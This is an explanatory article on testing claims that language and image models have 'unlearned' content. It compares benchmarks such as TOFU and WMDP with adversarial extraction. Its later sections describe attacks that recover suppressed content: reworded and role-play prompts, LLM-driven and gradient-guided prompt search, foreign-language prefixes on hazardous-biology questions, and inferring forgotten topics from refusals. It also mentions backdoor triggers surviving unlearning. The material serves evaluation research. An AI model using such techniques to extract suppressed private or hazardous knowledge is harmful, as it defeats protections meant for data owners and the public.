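# Testing claims that an AI model has unlearned content: ordinary prompts versus deliberate attacks

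## What does it mean to say that a model has unlearned something?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or content. Developers use it when a person wants their private details removed from a chatbot, when an artist or publisher objects to imitations of protected work, or when a model can help with something dangerous, such as making a biological weapon. For image generators, this is called concept erasure. The developer changes the generator so that it stops drawing a particular object, style or kind of content, such as Van Gogh's brushwork or nudity.

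The idea of unlearning owes a lot to privacy law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that machine learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data as well as the data themselves, though this reading is still disputed. On that reading, a company could comply by deleting the whole model. But that would also discard what the model learned from thousands or millions of other people's data, so researchers looked for a more targeted method.

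### How models store what they learn

A language model predicts text. Developers give it a very large amount of writing, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is near zero when the model gives the correct next token a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

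A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes how this works in Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter). An autoencoder first compresses each training picture into a smaller array of numbers. The training procedure adds random noise to that array, and a network learns to predict the noise using the picture's caption. A text encoder turns the caption into vectors, which cross-attention layers feed into the network. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts its predictions step by step. At each step it makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them to pull the picture towards the prompt.

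An engineer can delete a person's row from a database without changing the other rows. A model doesn't store its training data in separate records like this. Each training example slightly changes many weights, which many other examples also change. Bogen and colleagues conclude that nobody can cleanly find and delete a single training example in the weights. In *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) also point out that knowledge is stored in representations that many abilities share, so removing one association can disrupt unrelated behaviour.

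### Removal, suppression and the retrained model

The surest way to get data out of a model is to start again. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, the data whose effect should go, and a retain set, the data whose effect should stay, and trains a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This retain-only model cannot carry any influence from the forget set, because its training never touched it. Researchers call retraining the "gold standard" for that reason, and cheaper methods try to land close to it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the target as

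$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ the retain-only model. Training involves chance, so $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the whole spread of models that a procedure might produce. Dist is some chosen measure of distance, applied either to the weights or to the models' behaviour, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Methods for certified removal come with a proof of a bound like this one, though nearly all of them apply to much simpler models than a modern chatbot.

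Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs far too much, so researchers often study the comparison on a small scale. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned language models (trained existing models a little further) on all 200, and fine-tuned comparison models on the same material without the authors in the forget set. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, researchers know exactly which data the models should lose.

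In practice, a songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop reciting a song doesn't know which web pages, quotations and near-copies the model learned the words from. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built forget sets by searching the training data for matching words or passages, and found that unlearning these sets often suppressed the content only weakly.

People also use "unlearning" to mean suppression. Bogen and colleagues base their whole analysis on the difference between removal and suppression. Removal means that the information is no longer in the model's weights, while suppression means that it is still there but the model does not normally output it. They also count a filter outside the model that blocks certain answers as suppression, although it changes no weights.

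*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to explain how a model can hold information that it never shows. It divides the model into a backbone, which computes internal representations of the text, and a decoder, which turns those representations into words. A developer can make the decoder unresponsive to a sensitive fact, so that the output contains almost no information about it. But the information in the internal representations depends only on the backbone, and it stays above a fixed floor whatever the decoder does. This argument applies most strongly to methods that mainly retune the output end; a method that rewrites the backbone needs separate examination. In either case, a model's failure to produce a fact does not by itself show whether the fact is absent or suppressed. *Compared to What?* (2026) builds reference models in which a fact is present, absent or merely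 suppressed by construction, and uses them to check whether a diagnostic can tell the three apart.

A model can also still produce the content after a developer removes the data and retrains from scratch, and this gap is easier to overlook. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number, which a model may generate after deletion because it has seen plenty of other phone numbers. Their best example is CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it only on images under Creative Commons licences. Its training data include no unlicensed, in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do include personal photographs, for instance from Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse. A developer could widen the forget set to include those photographs, then people in costume, then other cartoon mice, but each step would also remove something that nobody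 had asked to have removed.

Yoon and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because a correctly unlearned model should still be able to state a fact that also appears in data the developer may lawfully keep. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of a definite set of data, and would use words such as suppression, editing or alignment for everything else. That would be tidier, but the broad usage is established, and some of the most important cases, such as knowledge useful for building weapons, never had a definite forget set.

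### The main methods

Most methods in use adjust the trained model. Three of them, all for language models, appear repeatedly in the experiments.

Gradient difference runs training backwards on the forget set and forwards on the retain set. In the notation of Maini and colleagues, it minimises $-L(S_F) + L(S_R)$, where $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $S_F$ the forget set and $S_R$ the retain set. The first term has no lower bound, so the optimiser can keep lowering it long after the content has disappeared. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed that without the retain term, the model's general usefulness soon drops to zero and it produces gibberish.

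Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is a repair for this. It borrows from preference training, in which developers give a model pairs of better and worse answers, and it keeps only the worse half: every answer in the forget set counts as a bad one. The loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

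where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model now gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how sharply the method responds. Once the model's probability for an answer has fallen well below the original, the fraction is close to zero and the push fades out. In their analysis the slide towards collapse is exponentially slower than with the backward step alone.

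Representation misdirection (RMU) targets a model's internal representations rather than its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* for unlearning hazardous knowledge, at first under the name CUT and with a direction that represented a novice's level of knowledge. In the now-standard form, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), training pushes the internal representation of forget-set text towards one fixed random vector and keeps the representation of retain-set text close to the original. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, liken the effect to flooding the model's internal signal with noise, which obscures its access to the knowledge without necessarily removing it.

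For image models, the two standard examples are ESD and UCE. ESD, from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), fine-tunes the noise-predicting network, and a frozen copy of the original model supplies the targets. As *FlowErase-RL* (2026) lays out, the target is

$$\epsilon^*(x_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon^*(x_t, c) - \epsilon^*(x_t)\big]$$

Here $\epsilon^*(x_t)$ is the frozen model's noise prediction for a noisy picture $x_t$ with no prompt, and $\epsilon^*(x_t, c)$ is its prediction when the prompt names the concept $c$. The bracketed term is how much naming the concept changes the prediction. ESD subtracts this change, scaled by a strength $\eta$, so that after training the words "Van Gogh" steer the picture away from Van Gogh's style. The ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers and suits artists' styles. The ESD-u variant changes the remaining layers and suits content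 such as nudity, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't name it.

UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), needs no training loop. *PIU* (2026) describes it as a single least-squares calculation on the cross-attention matrices that translate the prompt for the image network. The developer lists concepts to edit, $E$, each with a harmless substitute, and concepts to preserve, $P$, and solves for the new matrix $W$:

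$$\min_W \sum_{c \in E} \lVert Wc - v^*_c \rVert^2 + \sum_{c \in P} \lVert Wc - W_{\mathrm{old}}\,c \rVert^2$$

with $v^*_c$ the output that the substitute ought to give. "Van Gogh" might now arrive in the image network as plain "artist". The rest of the network, which does the drawing, stays exactly as it was.

None of these five methods comes with a proof that the resulting model matches a retain-only model. Yoon and colleagues class NPO as suppression of output probabilities and the RMU family as obfuscation of internal representations. Testing is therefore needed to find out what such methods achieve, and the answer depends on whether the tester has ordinary users or deliberate attackers in mind.

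### Threat models and two ways to measure a leak

A threat model describes who might seek the content in terms of their goal, access, knowledge and budget. The goal is what the attacker wants, such as one phone number, a whole chapter or a picture in a certain style. Access is how the attacker can use the model. Some attackers can only type prompts into a website, while others have the weights and can train the model further or feed in tuned vectors in place of words (soft prompts). Knowledge is what the attacker already has, such as the name of the developer's method or a sample of the missing material. The budget is the number of tries, the computing time and the money.

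Li and colleagues supply an early example with their WMDP benchmark, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They first assumed an adversary who sees only a model's output and token probabilities, and measured the model's accuracy on the questions. Their unlearning method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. They then tested a stronger attack, an automated search for an optimised prompt, which is guided by the model's gradients and so requires its weights. They ran this search on another model, Yi-34B, with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It extracted the answers from the original model in under 50 steps, while the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours on one graphics processor.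 They took this as a sign of robustness, which it was against that attacker, but they tested only two questions and one search method, and many people could run a longer search.

Their two experiments measure different quantities. Let $\ell(\theta, x)$ be the leak when a model with weights $\theta$ receives input $x$: 1 if the output contains the content, 0 if it does not, or something in between for partial matches. An average-case test estimates

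$$A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta, x)]$$

the expected leak over a distribution $P$ of ordinary prompts. An adversarial test looks for

$$M(\theta) = \max_{x \in X,\ \delta \in \Delta}\ \ell(\theta + \delta,\, x)$$

the largest leak over a permitted set of inputs $X$ and a permitted set of weight changes $\Delta$. The threat model fixes those two sets. For an attacker who can only type, $X$ contains text and $\Delta$ contains nothing but zero, meaning no change at all.

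The average leak and the maximum leak can be very different. If one prompt in 10,000 brings out the content, and all prompts are equally common, the average is 0.0001 and the maximum is 1. A tester can get a good estimate of the average from a decent random sample. Nobody can try every input, so a search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and a search that finds no leak may have been a poor search. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) reports a practical version of the maximum alongside the usual accuracy. This measure, Max-JB, is the highest accuracy that any of a varied set of jailbreaking methods achieves. Because it covers only known attacks, a new attack can raise it.

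Leakage above zero does not necessarily count against the developer, either. A model trained only on the retained data will also get some questions right, by guessing or from other sources, so its score is the sensible baseline.

### Three claims that a developer might make

"Our model has unlearned X" can stand for at least three statements:

- The data no longer influence the model.
- The content does not appear in ordinary use.
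- A stated attacker cannot bring the content out.

A developer who says that a model has unlearned something could be making any of three claims. The first is that the content no longer influences the model, which means the model matches one trained only on the retained data. The second is that the model leaks little of the content on average in ordinary use, and the third is that even the most an attacker can extract is small. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

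CommonCanvas shows that a model free of the offending data's influence can still produce the content in response to a very ordinary prompt. Attackers can do this more easily because they can supply information themselves. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's records. When someone enters that person's address and other details, the model infers the person's state of health from what it learned about similar people. This is a problem for the ranking in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey that puts equivalence to retraining at the top and says it holds against every class of adversary, including those with access to the weights. Retraining defeats an attacker looking for traces of the deleted data, but it doesn't remove content that the model can work out from the rest of its training or that the attacker supplies.

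Good behaviour in ordinary use proves just as little about the other claims. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must then make the model unlearn them. The model now declines every question from that collection, so an average-case test finds no leak. But it is still better at mathematics than if it had never been trained on the solutions, so their influence remains. Yoon and colleagues also cite several studies in which rewording a question or training the model a little further brought back content that had seemed forgotten.

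Even if a developer shows that an attacker with stated capabilities fails to extract the forget set, that data may still affect the model's behavior. For example, the forget set may consist of poisoned examples, planted to make the model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger. An attacker may fail to extract these examples even though the trigger still works.

An attack can fail to bring out content that ordinary users still see, because an attacker can try only a limited number of prompts. If the maximum over a set that included every ordinary prompt were zero, ordinary use would be safe too, since the average over a set can never exceed its maximum. But suppose that one ordinary prompt in a million brings out the content. An attacker who tries 100 ordinary prompts has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing it, and the developer can truthfully report that the attack failed. A service that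 answers ten million prompts a day will still leak the content about ten times a day, to people who were not looking for it.

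## What do tests on ordinary prompts show, and what do they miss?

Most published tests of unlearning put ordinary questions to the model and average the scores. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 papers on language-model unlearning from 2024 and found that 82% used one set of questions on the content the model should have unlearned and another on what it should still know. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers.

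### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and the model must forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10%). Maini and colleagues also test the model on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, because unlearning tends to damage related knowledge first. When they used gradient difference, scores on the remaining invented authors dropped sharply while scores on general facts barely changed.

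WMDP's questions have four options, and the tester takes as the model's answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. Publishing an exam on how to build weapons would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues wrote questions on knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material or forms part of it. To check this substitute, they compared it with 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

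Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP. If a model guesses at random whenever it can't answer a question, a score of $s$ means that it can answer $(s-0.25)/0.75$ of the questions without guessing. On that assumption, Zephyr-7B's fall from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions means that the share it can answer without guessing fell from 54% to about 6%.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Three of their six criteria represent the data owner, who wants the model not to recite the text, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was in the training data. The other three represent the developer, who wants the model to stay useful and the method to handle large forget sets and successive requests. To test recitation, they gave the model the opening of a passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the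 real one.

Their results show that the retain-only baseline can be far above zero. On questions about the news articles in the forget set, the original model scored 63.9 out of 100 and the retain-only model still scored 33.1. After NPO without a retain term, the model scored 0, but it also scored 0 on the articles it should have kept. With a retain term, the model almost stopped reciting the forget-set articles (1.2, against 58.4 before unlearning) but still scored 54.6 on questions about them, so a tester who measured only recitation would have wrongly concluded that unlearning had succeeded.

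Excessive unlearning can also reveal which text was in the training data. A model usually has a lower loss on text it trained on, so a low loss suggests that a passage was in the training data. But if unlearning pushes the loss far above that of comparable unseen text, the unusually high loss also makes the passage stand out.

For image generators, the tester writes plain prompts that name or imply the erased concept and generates a batch of pictures. A classifier, a separate model trained to recognise the concept, then counts the pictures that show it. The classifier's mistakes can skew this count. If it wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless pictures, a generator that never draws the concept will still appear to leak 1% of the time. If it misses half of the pictures that do show the concept, those leaks go uncounted.

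### Forget Quality, step by step

TOFU's main score for forgetting, Forget Quality, measures how hard it is to tell the unlearned model from the retain-only model by their behavior on the forget set.

The tester starts with a single question, such as which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 has supplied a rewording of that answer, $\tilde a$, and five wrong answers of the same form, $\hat a_1$ to $\hat a_5$, such as romance. The tester compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

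$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for the length of each answer. This Truth Ratio is low for a model that retains information about the author, and closer to 1 for a model that was never trained on text about her and assigns romance and historical fiction about the same probability.

The tester then works out $R$ for all $n$ questions in the forget set, once with each model. For any value $r$, some share of the questions has a Truth Ratio below $r$ in the unlearned model, and some other share does in the retain-only model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest difference between these two shares, $D$, and turns it into a p-value. With equal numbers of questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out as

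$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

with a ceiling of 1. That p-value is the Forget Quality. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that the tester has detected a difference between the models.

A high Forget Quality therefore means only that the test found no significant difference from the retain-only model, and a test with few questions can easily miss one. On the 40-question forget set, $D$ can reach 0.30 before $p$ drops below 0.05. A model could keep 12 of the 40 answers intact, match the retain-only model on the other 28, and still pass. On 400 questions, the same $D$ would give a p-value of about $5\times10^{-16}$.

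With only 40 questions, even a model that has had no unlearning can come close to passing. Maini and colleagues compared such a model with the retain-only model on the 400-question set and got a p-value of $2.4\times10^{-19}$. By the formula, that corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.33. The same $D$ on 40 questions would give a p-value of roughly 0.03.

The Truth Ratio also doesn't measure the text a model writes. A model that produces gibberish may assign the same tiny probability to right and wrong answers and so get a high Forget Quality, which is why Maini and colleagues also report a measure of general usefulness. The calculation also doesn't test whether an attacker can extract the content. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) reports values above 0.91 for several unlearning methods, yet attacks on the resulting models extracted the content in 72.8% to 84.3%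 of attempts. A low Forget Quality doesn't prove a leak either, because a model that assigns the right answer an abnormally low probability also differs from the retain-only model.

### What a clean result can support

Suppose that a tester sets p-values aside, simply counts leaks, and finds none. If the true leak rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

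$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large $n$, this is nearly $3/n$. The last column below assumes a service that receives a million prompts of the tested kind a day.

| Prompts tested, no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 72,000 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. But a tester who has seen 1,000 clean answers cannot tell from them whether the model leaks zero times a day or 3,000.

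The bounds also require the tested prompts to be a random sample of what users will send, which benchmark questions are not. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions about only two authors, so if the model has retained information about one of them, many of the answers may leak together. A clean average-case test can show only that the leak rate is probably below a stated figure for similar prompts, with answers produced and scored in the same way.

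A low leak rate offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. If a model leaks the content once in 10,000 prompts on average, a tester who tries 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of seeing no leak. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting the content, and the chance rises to 95% at 30,000 attempts. Making that many attempts takes patience or a short script, but no special skill.

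### Leaks and failures without an attacker

Repeated attempts help only if the answers vary. In most applications they do, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Benchmarks have often used greedy decoding instead, which always takes the most likely token and so gives the same answer each time a question is asked.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove everything about Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. With greedy decoding, the unlearning seemed to have worked. When they sampled many answers to each question, some were correct, and for 38% of the questions the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. The measured rates were lower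 than those bounds, so this does not mean that 38% of the questions leaked more than 10% of the time.

Scholten and colleagues also drew 1,024 answers to a single TOFU question and found that methods with identical greedy scores could have very different spreads of sampled answers. For gradient difference and gradient ascent (the same method without the retain term), the average sampled score across TOFU matched the greedy score. The greedy score therefore reflected the average but not the occasional bad answer. To account for this, they proposed adding twice the standard deviation to the mean, so that a method with rare but serious leaks scores worse than one with none.

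Thaker and colleagues changed the questions instead, using only prompts that a harmless user might plausibly type. In one experiment, they combined a TOFU question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. The retain-only model failed to name the forgotten author but answered the other question correctly. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused the whole prompt. ECO uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and scrambles them before they reach the model. It did not scramble the combined prompt, and the model correctly named both authors, including the one it was supposed to hide.

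In another experiment, they replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2" in general-knowledge questions that an RMU-treated model should still be able to answer. The right answer was still there, yet the model's accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing. The same change generally made the original model more accurate, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out.

In most of these failures, the model lost knowledge it should have kept, so they are stronger evidence of brittle unlearning than of leaks. Thaker and colleagues also showed that a system can score well without any change to the model's weights. They wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for a forgotten author's full name and blocks any match. It scored 100% on TOFU's two smaller forget sets and 99.7% on the largest, where it missed one exchange that gave only the author's last name.

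### How the benchmarks have changed

Benchmark designers have since responded to much of the criticism in those two 2024 papers. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combined TOFU, MUSE and WMDP in one software package. It added paraphrased versions of TOFU's questions, because TOFU had tested models on the same questions they were trained on. It also made MUSE's privacy test available for TOFU and added stress tests, such as further training and storing the weights at lower precision.

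They then tested the measures themselves by training 30 models on the forget set in various forms and 30 models without it, and checking how well each measure separated the two groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Simple word overlap with the correct answer scored 0.79, and the Truth Ratio scored 0.95. A basic jailbreak, which starts the model off with a phrase that agrees to answer, raised the score for word overlap only to 0.83.

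With the stress tests included, extraction strength was the best measure overall. It records how much of the correct answer the tester has to supply before the model completes the rest. A model that needs only the first few words has largely retained the answer, even if it would never have started that answer on its own.

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) turned the paired questions into a benchmark called BLUR. It has 400 pairs for TOFU and 200 for Harry Potter, plus multiple-choice questions in which several wrong options mention the forgotten subject. Existing methods did much worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks. Plain gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from fitting methods to the old questions.

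In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates success. They also had the models write their own answers, and found damage that the multiple-choice scores had not shown. Methods such as NPO often left a model unable to write coherently when asked about the forgotten subject.

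Max-JB, the worst-case jailbreak score, followed in 2026. But *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), a paper on a new unlearning method, still follows the older practice of measuring forgetting on WMDP by multiple-choice accuracy.

### Why developers should still run them

Average-case tests take little compute. Dorna and colleagues report that an experiment with their smallest TOFU model takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 20 GB of memory, and they analysed roughly 400 unlearned models. By contrast, Li and colleagues' search for an optimised prompt took more than seven hours.

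Tests on ordinary prompts are also repeatable. Two laboratories that use the same questions, decoding settings and scoring rules should get nearly the same result, so a developer can compare methods or check that an update has not brought the content back. The result of an attack, by contrast, depends partly on the attacker's skill and luck. Ordinary-prompt tests also include questions on knowledge the model was meant to keep, so they show how much unlearning has damaged that knowledge, which a search for leaks does not.

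The most important use of tests on ordinary prompts is to estimate how often a model harms users who aren't attacking it, which no other test does. For example, someone might ask a chatbot about a neighbour and receive a private phone number, or ask for a beach scene and get a nude. If a model fails on ordinary prompts, an attacker can succeed by typing the same prompts, so the developer can send the model back for more work before paying for an attack.

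## What can reworded and optimised prompts bring back?

An attacker who can only send text to a language model can still choose the wording of each prompt and keep trying. Researchers have tested how much unlearned content this can recover from models that did well on ordinary prompts.

### How attackers find a prompt

The simplest method is to reword the question by hand. An attacker might ask in another language, turn the question into a story, or tell the model that its first answer was wrong. The attacker needs a chat window and some idea of what to ask for.

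An attacker can also have a second language model reword the question. A program sends each version to the target model, scores the reply, and has the second model improve the most promising wordings. This requires many queries and a way to score the replies. In published tests, a judge model usually scores them by comparing them with the correct answer. A publisher who wants to show that a model still retains a book can use this method because they have the text, but it doesn't work for a thief looking for an unknown phone number.

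The third method uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the probability of the answer the attacker wants. Tokens can only be replaced whole, so the search uses the gradients to shortlist replacements, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, but the resulting prompt is ordinary text, so an attacker can run the search on a downloaded copy and then type the prompt into a website that runs the same model. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* cites earlier work in which prompts found this way worked on several other models.

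Attackers also have to know what a model has unlearned, and the model's refusals can help them find out. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) attacked three unlearning methods that teach a model to refuse. Using only the retained data and the ability to send prompts, they identified the unlearned subjects with 100% accuracy and reconstructed up to 95% of the questions about them.

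### High Forget Quality and high attack success

In August 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, compared ordinary and adversarial tests on the same models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. Four change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simpler NPO that needs no reference model) and AltPO (which also rewards plausible false answers). The other two change only the model's input. SPUL adds a soft prompt, and ICUL adds worked examples that include a wrong answer to the question.

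SPUL and ICUL had much lower Forget Quality, which fell below 0.01 when the forget set grew to 20 authors. Gupta and colleagues therefore attacked only the four methods that change the weights, using the smallest forget set, which has 40 questions about two authors. They tried eight kinds of prompt on each question, including role play, appeals to authority and hypothetical framings. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

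| Method | Forget Quality | Average attack success | Least successful kind of prompt | Most successful kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |

Before any unlearning, the same attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases on average, so unlearning lowered the average success rate by only 3 to 15 percentage points. The averages also understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, because someone who tries all eight kinds of prompt needs only one to work. That attacker would succeed on at least the share of questions shown in the last column.

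Translation alone seemed to recover very little. Gupta and colleagues put the 40 questions into seven other languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. But for this test they measured word overlap with the correct answer instead of using the judge, so an accurate reply in Arabic would have scored about zero if the correct answer was in English. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had leak rates of 0%, while German had 10%. Gupta and colleagues give no rate for the original model on the translated questions, so the low overall rate may be due to the measure as much as to the unlearning.

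### How much of that success was real?

To check the judge, one of the researchers read ten replies without seeing its scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. The researchers had picked these ten to cover a range of cases, and even in a random sample, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The judge was wrong in all three disagreements. When asked about one author's parents, a florist and a game developer, the SimNPO model said they were an architect and a journalist. The judge scored this answer at 0.739, well above the threshold. It also scored a wrong answer about an author's genre above the threshold, at 0.213, and a correct disclosure below it, at 0.190.

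Gupta and colleagues also defend the judge by citing a correlation of 0.924 between its scores and word overlap with the correct answers. But the invented answer about the parents has nearly the same wording as the true one apart from the two occupations. A wrong answer can therefore score highly on both measures, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

A larger gap is that the study reports no attacks on a retain-only model. Such a model could still guess the answers to some questions, such as those about the birthplace (Kuwait City) and gender of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. It would also have learned the style of TOFU's answers from the other 198 authors, so it could invent fluent answers of the kind the judge sometimes passes.

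Let $a$ be the attack success rate on the unlearned model, $u$ the rate on the original model and $b$ the unknown rate on a retain-only model. The share of the removable leakage that is still there is

$$\frac{a-b}{u-b}$$

For SimNPO, $a$ is 74.7% and $u$ is 87.5%. If the attacks succeeded on a retain-only model 10% of the time, 83% of the leakage would remain. At a 50% success rate, the share would be 66%, and at 70% it would be 27%. Calculating Forget Quality already requires a retain-only model, so measuring that success rate would have taken little extra work.

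Some of the recovered answers are clearly genuine. The AltPO model correctly said that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, and the NPO model reproduced a long sentence about another author's parents word for word. Nobody could guess these from the questions. The pattern of leaks also counts against guessing as the main explanation, because guessing should produce apparent leaks on the same easy questions in every model. Correlations between the four models' leakage scores on the same questions and kinds of prompt ranged from only -0.02 to 0.29, although an unreliable judge would also lower them. The study therefore shows that these models leak, but the 72.8% to 84.3% range does not measure how much they retained.

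### What the "direct" prompts show

One of the eight kinds of prompt, called "direct", did little more than ask the question and request a factual answer. Direct prompts succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, and did better than the average over all eight kinds on three of the four models. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), the team's own summary, describes a gap that appeared when they changed the questions and used strategic prompts, but the results for direct prompts suggest that strategy made little difference.

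The small number of questions doesn't explain the gap either. With 40 questions, the Forget Quality test can miss 12 retained answers, but the direct prompts succeeded on 31 to 33 questions.

Several explanations remain. The unlearning may have applied only to the exact wording of the benchmark questions, so slight rewording got around it. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) supports this, because in its experiments, recovery rose as prompts moved further from the standard test wording. Forget Quality may also have missed the leaks because it doesn't measure what the model writes. Or the judge may have counted too many wrong answers as leaks.

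To choose between these, a tester would put the 40 original questions to the models and score the replies with the same judge. Gupta and colleagues do not report that test. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used smaller models and a different judge. They found that models leaked in less than 5% of cases when asked unaltered TOFU questions, and that automated search recovered far more. If slight rewording was enough to make Gupta and colleagues' models leak, their result is mainly a failure of the ordinary test, because a tester who read the replies to a few paraphrases would have found the leaks without any attack.

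### Rewording questions about hazardous biology

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, and their guessing rate is known. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used the biology questions from WMDP to test eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They assumed an attacker who sees the model's replies and token probabilities and knows which subject the developer tried to remove. They reworded the questions as conversations and poems, translated them, removed the technical terms, and added irrelevant text in other languages.

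Only ELM, which trains a model to respond to a subject as a novice would, clearly failed. It had lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 66.5% to about 30%, but accuracy rose to 57.3% when Jang and colleagues put irrelevant text in one language before each question. This recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy without any prompt search or access to the weights. No other rewording recovered nearly as much, so a tester who left out that language would have missed most of the recovery.

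Rewording the prompts barely changed the results for RMU and two other methods, which also kept most of the model's general ability. The remaining four methods also resisted rewording, but they had made the model worse at general questions, so some of their robustness may come from broader damage to the model.

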